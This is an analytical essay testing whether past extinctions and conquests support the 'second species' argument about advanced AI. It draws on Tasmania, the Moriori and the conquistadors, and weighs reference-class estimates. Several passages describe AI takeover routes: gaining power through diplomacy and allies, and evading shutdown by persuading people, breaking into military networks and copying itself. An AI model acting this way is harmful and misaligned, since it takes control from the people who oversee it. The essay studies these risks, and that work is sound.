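Between 3,000 and 15,000 Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British settled it in 1803, according to Twain's Geography's *Tasmanian Genocide*. TheCollector's *Who Was the Last Aboriginal Tasmanian?* puts the number at about 7,000 at first and 5,000 by 1818, when there were about as many colonists. Fighting was infrequent while a few thousand poorly equipped colonists kept to two river valleys. SBS's *Is Tasmania's Black War a tragic case of lest we remember?* gives two causes for the war that followed. By the mid-1820s settlers were moving into the interior and taking Aboriginal land. White men also outnumbered white women six to one, and some used violence to get sex from Aboriginal women and children.

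The Black War killed more than 200 colonists and probably at least 600 Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but they captured two people. The colonists' main advantage was that they could replace their losses. Ships kept bringing more colonists, who numbered over 20,000 by 1830, while the Aboriginal population had no outside source of people. Some models of the Neanderthals' replacement rely on the same imbalance.

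Historians disagree about how many of the deaths were due to disease. Geoffrey Blainey wrote that disease had killed most of the victims by 1830. According to the encyclopedia article *Black War*, Lyndall Ryan argues that infectious diseases did not take hold until the late 1820s, so settler violence must have caused most of the earlier decline. Colonists saw little of the interior in those years and could have missed an outbreak, but Ryan's account fits the evidence better than an unreported epidemic does.

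Between 1830 and 1835 the authorities removed most of the survivors to Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island. About 220 people lived there in 1833 and 46 in 1847. Respiratory disease killed most of the others, despite a resident doctor. The government had put the victims where they fell ill, so it would be misleading to count these simply as deaths from disease. Another encyclopedia article, *Aboriginal Tasmanians*, reports that historians still debate whether the whole sequence of events meets the United Nations definition of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group.

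Colonial writers declared the Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct when a woman named Truganini died in 1876, and again after Fanny Cochrane Smith died in 1905. Both declarations were false, because communities descended from Aboriginal women had survived in Tasmania and on the Bass Strait islands. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Attempted Genocide in Tasmania* cites the 2016 census, which counted 23,572 Indigenous people in the state. Some of them have roots elsewhere in Australia, so the figure isn't a count of Aboriginal Tasmanian descendants.

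### The Moriori

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 700 kilometres south-east of Wellington, New Zealand. They had the same Polynesian ancestry as the Māori, and the two peoples had lived apart for only a few centuries. An ancestor named Nunuku had forbidden killing after a bloody conflict. By 1835 the Moriori had kept his law for 24 generations, according to *The British* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia.

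In November and December of that year, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship. They came from a country where tribes had been fighting with muskets for decades. The voyage had left them weak, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. When the newcomers turned hostile, 1,000 Moriori men met in council. The younger men wanted to fight, pointing out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods, and the council chose to obey it.

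The Māori invaders walked across the islands to claim the land. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* says they followed their own custom in killing roughly one in five or six Moriori and enslaving the rest. Estimates of the number killed in this first massacre range from just over 200 to about 300, out of a population that *Moriori genocide*, an encyclopedia article, puts at 1,700. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths by 1863, so at least four-fifths of the deaths came after the massacre. Captors killed some of these Moriori, and others died of introduced diseases or of what the Moriori called *kongenge*, despair. Only 101 Moriori were left in 1862. Epidemics also killed Māori on the islands, but the Māori were not enslaved.

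Two peoples with recent common ancestors met on a small island, and the side with fewer people won. Muskets, experience of war and the Moriori decision not to fight explain much of the outcome. The council had considered the numbers and the danger, and the law had kept the peace for centuries among people who all observed it, so the decision should not be treated as a failure of intelligence. The destruction was not complete. Davis and Solomon report in *Moriori* that 738 people gave their descent as Moriori in the 2013 census, and National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* describes the settlement the community signed with the government in 2020.

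### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

In Cambodia, better-educated people were more likely to be victims. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that ruled from April 1975 to January 1979, emptied the cities, closed the secondary schools and treated educated people as obstacles to a new society. Two researchers who worked for the court that tried the regime's leaders estimated that 1.75 to 2.2 million of roughly 8 million people died, 800,000 to 1.3 million of them violently (Cambodia Tribunal Monitor, *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results*, 2010).

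Damien de Walque (2004), in *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia*, tested whether the regime had singled out educated people. He used a survey from 2000 in which 15,557 women reported what had happened to their 78,852 brothers and sisters. The survey did not record the siblings' schooling, so he used each woman's own schooling before 1975 as a sign of her family's. Among men with a sister who had attended secondary school, 25.5% died between 1975 and 1979, compared with 14.7% of other men. The difference among women was too small to rule out chance. People from urban families also died more often than those from rural ones (14.7% against 8.9%).

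The true differences were probably larger, because the survey could not include families with no surviving sister. In most developing countries at peace, educated and urban people live longer than others.

Schooling is a poor measure of intelligence, and in Cambodia it depended heavily on money and on living near a school. Some of the killers were educated too. Pol Pot and several other leaders had studied in Paris, and Khieu Samphan, the head of state, had a doctorate in economics. Being educated made people targets, and the victims had no weapons against a regime that controlled an army and the food supply.

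### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argued in a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that an AI starting with few resources could take over without becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He cites three conquerors as precedents. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, according to Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within about six years.

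The conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. They fought mostly with swords, their guns took two minutes to reload, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. Kokotajlo thinks experience explains the rest of their advantage. They had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before and were good at judging whom to court and which promises they could break, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. On his account, conquerors take over largely through diplomacy. They persuade people that they are better rulers to rally around than their rivals, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

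Historians stress how much those allies contributed. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so about 1% of his army or less was Spanish. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argued that the region's many peoples were often hostile to one another and sought outside help against their rivals. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, had their own reasons to use the Spaniards. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's account, in which recruiting allies is the mechanism. But it means that the Spaniards' own advantages achieved less than they seem to have when the allies are left out, and that the Spaniards needed a society that was already divided.

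The other objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and before he returned, and it killed the new emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca ruler before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that an empire that has lost 90% of its people still vastly outnumbers a few hundred soldiers. His critics answered that such an empire loses far more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses too. Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

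He is right about Afonso, but Afonso captured ports with ships that carried heavy cannon, which is a smaller feat than conquering an inland empire. West Africa is a better test of how much immunity mattered, because the diseases there worked against the Europeans. In the early nineteenth century nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year, mostly of malaria and yellow fever. Europeans controlled little of the African interior until late in that century, when they had quinine and much better guns.

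When an audience member asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Other conquistadors met opponents they could not beat. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up horses, drove the Spaniards out of most of their land after 1598 and stayed independent until the 1880s. Three successes show that a small force can sometimes take over a large society, which is all Kokotajlo's argument needs, but they don't show how often it happens. He doesn't claim that the conquistadors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. He suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI an advantage like the one experience gave the conquistadors, but the conquests can't test that.

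### What the victors wanted

Conquest is also different from extermination. Cortés and Pizarro wanted subjects who would pay tribute and work, so every death deprived them of labour. The Spaniards at first governed through local rulers and existing systems of tribute. Millions of people still speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca Empire, and more than a million speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. These conquests are therefore much better evidence of how a society can lose control of its future than of how one people wipes out another.

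Tegmark's contrast between useful horses and inconvenient ants fits Mexico and Tasmania fairly well. The settlers of Tasmania wanted grazing land and had convicts to work it, so they saw the inhabitants as an obstacle. But being useful did not reliably protect people. Gold miners on Hispaniola needed Indigenous workers but worked them to death, then brought in captives from other islands and from Africa. The Moriori were useful as slaves, but their numbers still fell by 94% in less than thirty years.

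An outside power ended the persecution in two of these cases. A New Zealand magistrate proclaimed the Moriori free in 1863, after their elders had petitioned the governor for years. The Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979.

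## Whether intelligence was the cause, and how far one species can show it

Conflicts between human groups can't show the effect of a difference in intelligence, because nobody has found an innate difference in intelligence between the groups. The animals that people wiped out were far less intelligent than people, but that difference may not have caused their extinction. People are also heavier than dodos were, for example, and nobody thinks the difference in weight explains why dodos went extinct.

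According to one of the five denials, people have wiped out other species, but intelligence was not the reason. Three kinds of evidence would count against this: that the damage grows with the gap in intelligence, that it begins when the intelligence appears, and that no other explanation, such as numbers, tools or disease, fits the facts better.

### Whether a wider gap does more damage

Humans have the widest lead in intelligence and have done the most damage, but the pattern does not hold among other animals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He takes the danger from AI seriously, but calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". He also thinks it is debatable whether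 intelligence best explains human control over other species.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* includes the objection that elephants don't dominate moths. This is a weak test because the two animals want almost none of the same things. The tree snake on Guam is a better test because it was eating the birds, and it won despite being less intelligent than they were.

Intelligence might still matter a great deal above a certain level. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, argues that prey evolve speed, armour or poison over many generations, while people can reason about cause and effect and invent a trap within a lifetime. He says this is why people have such an advantage over other species, and cites the loss of large animals wherever people first arrived. If he is right, elephants and chimpanzees may not be intelligent enough to gain this advantage.

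That would fit the facts, but only one living species is above the supposed threshold, so any other human peculiarity would fit them equally well. The statistical studies don't show that intelligence was the cause either. The mammals that survived the ice-age losses had larger brains, but that is evidence about the victims' intelligence rather than that of humans. In East Africa, too much else changed while hominin brains were growing to isolate the effect of brain growth.

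### Whether the timing fits

*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) estimated when 351 mammal species died out over the past 126,000 years and looked for jumps in the extinction rate. The best-supported model has four jumps: 64,000–32,000 years ago, 16,000–9,500 years ago, 2,300–600 years ago and 180–120 years ago. The first two overlap with people reaching Australia and the Americas. The best-supported model for Africa, where *Homo sapiens* has lived longest, has no jump. Africa lost 15 of its 1,027 mammal species, while the Caribbean lost 47 of 92.

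Human brains reached their present size long before extinctions increased. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, measured casts of the inside of 20 fossil skulls and found that *Homo sapiens* already had brains of present-day size 300,000 years ago. People with brains as large as ours therefore lived through at least 60,000 years of Andermann's record before extinctions increased.

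Brain shape fits the timing better. Neubauer and colleagues found that it reached its modern form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so a change in the brain could have preceded the first jump. But Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, compared the skulls of early and modern children. The inside of the skull had the same shape in both groups until the brain stopped growing, and the adults differed only because the face and the base of the skull kept growing. They concluded that the human brain has hardly changed in 200,000 years.

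A lucky mutation about 50,000 years ago could also have made people more creative without changing the skull. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* objects that Neanderthal culture seems to have begun changing faster at about the same time. The paper suggests instead that an unstable climate favoured people with a rich culture over other large predators, and that the number of people then grew.

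No change in the human brain can explain the later extinctions. What changed in New Zealand was the arrival of people, who were no more intelligent than their ancestors on other Pacific islands. The moa disappeared within about two centuries of their landing.

Species losses do track human population. Andermann and colleagues predicted the decline in mammal species with 96% accuracy from human population density alone, compared with 64% from global temperature. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model in which nothing ever changes scores 59%, and any variable that rose slowly and then steeply would probably do well. A global temperature curve can also miss local changes. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, used the number of dated remains to estimate changes in human and animal populations in North America.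 They linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate.

The timing suggests that intelligence didn't trigger the extinctions, but it could still have been a cause. *Expanding the causal menu* (Planer and Pain, 2024) uses the example of lighting a fire, which takes both a struck match and oxygen. People say the match caused the fire because the oxygen was there all along. Over the past 126,000 years, intelligence was more like the oxygen, and what changed before each wave of extinctions was that people arrived somewhere, multiplied or acquired new tools. But explaining why people reached New Zealand and chimpanzees didn't requires comparing species, which differ in intelligence and also in hands, language and much else.

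### Intelligence or accumulated culture

Many anthropologists would say the important difference is culture. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, argues that the tools and knowledge people depend on do not come mainly from individual brain power. He describes 27 Americans who set out across Panama in 1854 under Lieutenant Isaac Strain. They were experienced frontiersmen, but when their fishhook broke they could not make one that worked, and they poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and a toad. Six died before a British party with local Cuna guides rescued the others. The Cuna had lived in that forest for centuries, and monkeys with much smaller brains also did well there.

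Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe a case closer to an experiment. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, whose families buried their possessions with them. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them, and their population shrank. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the population grew again. The group's intelligence presumably did not fall and rise with its numbers.

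Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The people who caused extinctions also relied on knowledge built up by others. No settler in New Zealand had invented the ocean-going canoe, and no fur hunter in the Commander Islands had worked out alone how to build a ship. Henrich adds that larger and better-connected populations accumulate knowledge faster. Population size, culture and technology therefore reinforce one another, and it is hard to say which of them caused the extinctions.

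Strain's men were presumably about as intelligent as the Cuna, so these examples show that individual intelligence is not enough, but not that it is unimportant. Testing whether it matters would require raising different kinds of minds in the same culture. Winthrop and Luella Kellogg, two American psychologists, came close in 1931 when they raised an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to simple requests, but she never learned to speak.

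The usual reply to Henrich is that culture like ours requires an unusual mind. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, simulated populations of learners and found that the best results on hard tasks came from highly intelligent individuals who seldom invented and mostly recombined what others already knew. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports a tournament of learning strategies in which trying to improve on copied behaviour often failed. Knowing when to attempt an improvement may require abilities that few animals have.

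Henrich accepts that people learn from one another much better than other apes do, but he disagrees about what came first. He thinks accumulating culture drove the growth of the human brain, because people needed to store and pass on more and more information. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, similarly argue that the mental skills behind culture evolved as adaptations to the way hunter-gatherers lived together. If so, human intelligence could be partly a result of culture and still be necessary for it now.

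Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, propose that human culture is special because it has no fixed limits. They doubt that accumulation explains human dominance, because some animal cultures also accumulate. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024).

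Much of this dispute depends on what "intelligence" means. The broad definition used so far includes a talent for learning from others, so Henrich's explanation is partly about intelligence. On that definition the denial is probably wrong, because a species with a chimpanzee's mind could hardly have built the boats and weapons that these extinctions required. If intelligence means only what one person can work out alone, the denial is much more plausible.

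### Hundreds of victims, one destroyer

In nearly all the firm cases of a more intelligent species wiping out a less intelligent one, the more intelligent species was *Homo sapiens*. Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand are fairly separate tests of whether the arrival of people endangers animals. But the newcomers were the same species each time, so even a long list of these extinctions doesn't show that intelligence makes a species more dangerous.

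Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. When n cases come from one source, and ρ measures how alike that makes them on a scale from 0 to 1, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 351 extinctions and ρ = 0.1, that is about ten. With ρ = 0.5 it is about two. If the question is what the destroyer's intelligence contributed, ρ is close to 1, because the destroyer hardly varied, and the 351 extinctions are worth little more than one.

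Svenning and colleagues argue that the spread of *Homo sapiens* was a unique event in Earth's history, so it could explain an equally unusual loss of large animals. That is reasonable evidence that people caused the loss. But besides being intelligent, people also cook, throw accurately, talk, keep dogs and eat almost anything. Because all these traits arrived together, we can't tell from the record which of them mattered.

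Other hominins would be the obvious species to compare with ours as a cause of extinctions. Andermann and colleagues repeated their analysis using the population of the whole genus *Homo* instead of our species alone, and accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The drop is small, and nobody knows whether Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans, so we can't tell from it what intelligence added.

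### Extinctions nobody saw

The record also overrepresents human cases because people leave more evidence. Hunters leave butchered bones and hearths, and since 1500 they have often left ship's logs too. If one carnivore starved out another a million years ago, at most two sets of fossils with uncertain dates would survive. If people and other animals had each caused 100 extinctions, and researchers could identify the species responsible in half of the human cases but only one in fifty of the others, they would know of 50 human cases and two nonhuman ones.

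Andermann and colleagues could correct for part of what the fossil record misses. If a species left 11 fossils spread over 100,000 years, the gaps between them average 10,000 years, so the species probably outlived its last known fossil by about that long. This correction improves the date of an extinction but doesn't identify its cause, and it can't be used for species that left no fossils.

At the start of the record, before any of the jumps, roughly one mammal species died out every 4,000 to 5,000 years. At that rate, 25 to 30 species would have died out over the whole period even without the jumps. Some of them may have died out because of a more intelligent competitor, but nobody could tell.

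A subtler bias is that humans, the most intelligent species, are also the only one that keeps written records. The extinctions they describe best are the ones they were present for, and they caused most of those. Written history would therefore be full of extinctions caused by the most intelligent species even if intelligence had nothing to do with them.

No species can record its own extinction either. Imagine 1,000 planets on each of which an intelligent species meets a more intelligent one. On half of the planets the meeting has a 90% chance of wiping out the less intelligent species, and on the other half a 10% chance. About 50 of these species survive on the dangerous planets and 450 on the safer ones, and all of them can truthfully say they have never been wiped out. Survival is still some evidence of living on a safer planet, since 90% of the survivors do, though philosophers disagree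 about how to weigh such evidence. Humans hardly have even this evidence, because as far as anyone knows they have never met a more intelligent species.

### Definitions that move

People can also protect a claim by redefining it whenever someone produces a counterexample. The moa's extinction is one of the best-documented cases, but it clearly refutes only one of the five denials.

| Denial | Does the moa refute it? | Reason |
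| --- | --- | --- |
| No species has ever done it | Yes | People caused the loss of all nine species |
| No nonhuman species has | No | The hunters were human |
| No species has done it deliberately | No | Nothing suggests that the settlers wanted the birds gone |
| No species has done it because of its intelligence | Depends on the definition | The settlers relied on inherited skills, and their prey was naive and bred slowly |
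| No species has done it to a near equal | No | Moa were far less intelligent than people |

Each denial is a reasonable claim. But someone who asserts the first may hear about the moa and reply that humans don't count. If they then hear about the rats on Big South Cape Island, they can say that people brought the rats, or that the rats didn't mean to do it. At that point no evidence could refute the claim, because nobody can show that a rat intended to wipe out a species.

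The claim that smarter species wipe out others can be stretched in the same way. Examples are easy to find if we treat subspecies as species, as with Tegmark's rhino, and count species that have only declined as wiped out.

The solution is to say in advance what would count as an example. Richards and colleagues could have said whether an introduced rat counts as a nonhuman example, and Tegmark could have said whether the loss of a subspecies is enough.

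## What the record can support about advanced AI

The second-species argument uses past extinctions to warn about AI, but several of its steps have nothing to do with extinctions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that intelligence gives people power over other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they will therefore face the problem of keeping power over something more powerful than themselves. He had called this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, he wrote that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what people allow.

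Gorillas are still alive, so Russell's example is about control, not extinction. He defines power as the ability to get what one wants regardless of what others want or do. If machines take power from people, he expects the cause to be goals that people specified badly. He also rejects a single scale of intelligence for machines, because a chess program plans well but has no memory, while a search engine has a large memory but cannot plan.

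In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) named the argument and split it into four premises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work people do.

| Ngo's premise | What past extinctions tell us about it |
| --- | --- |
| People will build AI much more intelligent than themselves | Nothing |
| This AI will act on its own and pursue large-scale goals | Very little, because evolution shaped the goals of every species in the record |
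| Those goals will conflict with what people want | Nothing about AI, though they show that a conflict needs no hostility |
| The AI will gain control of humanity's future | Something, because one species has gained such control over others |

Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third and the second, assuming in each case that the lower-numbered premises hold. He concedes that his reasoning about AI's goals may rely too much on treating AI like a person. He adds that people succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. Finding out whether training gives AI anything like that drive would require studying the training itself, since fossils provide no evidence about it.

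Carlsmith's 2021 report uses the comparison with other species only as background. Its main argument has six premises: by 2070 people will be able to build AI that makes plans and understands how power works, they will have strong incentives to do so, making such AI safe will be much harder than making it attractive to use, some of it will seek power in harmful ways, this will grow until people permanently lose control, and that loss will be a catastrophe. He put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. He didn't base that estimate on past extinctions, such as those of moa and mammoths. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith gives a two-line version of the case for concern, which is that AGI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than people, and that this is scary. He calls it an intuition pump, a comparison that prompts a judgement without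 proving it.

None of these versions ends in extinction, so anyone who predicts that AI will wipe people out also has to argue that losing control would lead to people dying out.

### How both sides used the comparison in 2025 and 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, adds that step. Kelsey Piper, reviewing the book in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, 2025), reports that they cite human dominance over animals to show that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could destroy humanity. A tiger can eat a person, but people could kill every tiger and have to work at not doing so by accident. This is less true of rats and coyotes, or of the emus that outran the Australian army in 1932. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people tend to die as a side effect if AI uses the world's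 resources for its own ends and doesn't care about them. Parreys' thermal snail died this way when people pumped out the groundwater that fed its lake.

Piper accepts that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, but she complains that the book barely argues for two other claims its case depends on: that nobody can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Lawfare's review lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI's goals with people's, whether an AI with different goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Past extinctions are evidence only about the second question.

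Among the sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the word "intelligence". In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they replace it with two separate ideas, capability and power, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the power even when AI is very capable. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that a gain in capability affects society through a long chain of causes.

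Human prehistory partly supports the view that capability does not quickly bring power. People had brains of present-day size for more than 200,000 years before extinctions increased. Their capability did eventually bring them power, though, and AI starts out with much of the knowledge that people took all that time to build.

Tegmark was still contrasting useful horses with inconvenient ants in October 2026. Klotz, however, argued that year that intelligence mainly endangers the species that has it.

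### What share of species a newcomer wipes out

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) tries to quantify the comparison using reference classes, sets of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to a future one. One class covers the share of other species that die out when a much more capable species appears. The fifty-year estimates range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. The 67% is the share of megafauna genera lost after people arrived, and the figure for megafauna species is 50%.

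Most of the spread comes from Freitas-Groff's decision to divide the damage people did by the number of species he might call intelligent. He does this because, as far as he knows, the species other than humans have wiped out nothing.

| Loss | People alone | Spread over 8 great apes | Spread over 450 primates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34.1% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
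| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The top row is enough to show why the two means differ so much. The arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%, nearly all of it due to the first number. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the root and converts back:

(1 × 0.0667 × 0.00111)^(1/3) = 0.042, or a probability of about 4.0%

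A geometric mean multiplies the estimates together, so a very small number pulls it down as much as a very large one pulls it up. His full list contains many more small numbers than large ones, including estimates that each introduced mammal predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by only 0.58%, and each introduced herbivore by zero. The fifty-year version also gives weight to the possibility that AI would take as long as people did to cause extinctions, in which case the losses estimated from the human record would be zero for that period. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next-lowest value. The results are sensitive to such choices, and a later table in the same document gives 8.2% and 0.9% for the same two means.

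The arithmetic mean seems the better choice here because each of the three numbers in the top row is based on a different assumption about what AI resembles. They aren't three rough measurements of one quantity. If there is a one-in-three chance that people are the right comparison, that possibility alone contributes almost 17 percentage points to the mean.

Neither mean can be used to decide which species belong in the class. Dividing by 450 counts every lemur and marmoset species as a trial in which a superintelligent species might have wiped out others and didn't. Someone who thinks AI will be as far ahead of people as people are of lemurs has no reason to count lemurs. For those who think any lead in intelligence should matter, the divisor could instead be all 6,000 or so living mammal species, which would reduce 50% to 0.008%.

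The comparison depends just as much on which animals stand in for humans. People were the newcomers in every case, yet over the past 126,000 years Africa lost 1.5% of its mammal species and the Caribbean lost 51%. Worldwide, 351 mammal species are known to have died out in that time, only about one in twenty of all mammal species. Humans are large and slow to breed, like the worst-hit animals, but unlike any of them, they number more than eight billion and live on every continent.

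Freitas-Groff also tried other classes. From threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological war, he gets an average chance of human extinction of 0.0054% over fifty years, less than a thousandth of the figure from species. When he combines everything, his average estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from about 0.03% to 4%. He estimates that AI would control 16–26% of human resources.

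Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can always answer with a different class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to get a high or low estimate. Here, giving more weight to what people did to other animals leads to more worry about AI. That is useful to know, but it leaves people disagreeing about which class to choose.

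### Which properties past destroyers shared

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt looked for properties that past causes of disaster shared and checked which of them AI has. He counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. Many new technologies arrived in that period, but none caused such a disaster by itself. He therefore thinks a new technology deserves special worry only if it resembles the causes of past disasters.

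Steinhardt sorts those causes, along with the causes of animal extinctions, into a few groups: huge natural events, organisms that copy themselves and meet victims with no defence against them, and groups of people acting together. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and people have not evolved to resist it. Developers could also train it to coordinate in groups far larger than the 150 or so people he thinks human minds evolved to handle. From the historical rate, he puts the chance of a disaster killing 10% of humanity in the next 25 years at about 5%. He adds 10 percentage points for AI, a figure based on his own judgement and not calculated from the record.

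This approach avoids the dispute over whether intelligence causes extinctions, which the essay leaves open. The chytrid fungus and the snake on Guam fit Steinhardt's list without being clever. But so do many harmless things, since nearly every introduced species copies itself and meets animals that have never seen it before, and most are not known to have wiped out anything.

The essay mislabels a figure when it puts the losses of the late Quaternary at 34% of all mammals. Freitas-Groff gives 34.1% for large and medium-sized mammals, and both sources seem to have used the same Wikipedia article. The narrower label must be right, since the known losses among all mammals come to about 5%.

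The mistake affects the essay's next step, which compares 34% with a normal loss of about 4% over 40,000 years and concludes that extinctions ran at ten times the usual rate. With the right figure for all mammals, that comparison would show almost no excess extinction. A different comparison still supports the conclusion. At the rate Andermann and colleagues found at the start of their record, 25 to 30 mammal species would have died out over the whole period, but 351 did, which is 12 to 14 times as many.

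Steinhardt also requires that the destroyer not need its victim in order to reproduce. AI does not yet meet that condition.

### Whether AI would go on needing people

Richards and colleagues' main objection is that AI acting alone could not take any of their three routes to extinction. They argue that it doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy and chips. It can't hunt people. Its effect on the climate depends on how much computing people choose to build, since "data centers do not build themselves". A superintelligence would presumably recognize that it depends on people and try to keep them alive. To manage without them, it would need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people could stop at each step towards building these.

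They accept that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill people if all of this were automated. The Dartmouth student who answered them focuses on this concession. The student agrees that AI depends on people for now, but argues that governments have economic and military reasons to hand over more and more infrastructure to it, and that the danger is the same whether that takes 15 years or 150. People might also lose control long before AI could do without them, and survive only because it found them useful.

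A species can decline sharply when people no longer need its work, as horses did. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks took over their work. Horses did not go extinct, partly because people like them.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. They think the later ones would probably fail because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places so that nobody could switch it off. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, but they work only if developers can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the six-month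 pause that campaigners asked for in 2023.

The reply about later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at persuasion and planning. Even with those skills, an AI that pays or tricks people into running its power plants still depends on them. That dependence would protect humanity as a whole from sudden extinction, but not from losing control. The Aztecs lost their empire to Cortés even though he needed local allies for nearly all of his army.

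Progress in robotics will partly determine how long the dependence lasts. In 2023, Richards and colleagues wrote in Noema that robotics was advancing far more slowly than AI and would probably continue to, because AI's rapid progress was tied to the digital world. That premise has weakened, because progress in the digital world is carrying over into robotics. In the same year, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, which controls a robot arm with a model that had learned partly from text and images on the web. Other developers have since built robot controllers in a similar way, and carmakers have tried out humanoid robots in their factories.

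Trials in a car factory are still a long way from running a mine or a chip factory. If a robot completes each step of a job 95% of the time, it will complete all 20 steps of a 20-step job only 36% of the time (0.95^20), unless its failures are noticed and corrected. At present, a person often has to do that. The dependence objection is right about today, but it gives less reassurance about the next decade than it did in 2023.

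### Whether it matters that people design AI

Carlsmith thinks another disanalogy is more important than the doubts about intelligence. People can influence many parts of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Freitas-Groff likewise mentions the fact that people design AI as a reason his figures from other species could be too high.

Russell replies that a designer's influence is only as good as their instructions, because an AI that pursues a fixed goal very competently will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Piper similarly points out that, with current methods, companies push their models to behave in certain ways, but the models still sometimes do things nobody at the company wanted. Yet the models answer easy sums correctly every time, so training can make some behaviour reliable. After reading the book, Piper was still unsure whether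 training could reliably shape an AI's goals.

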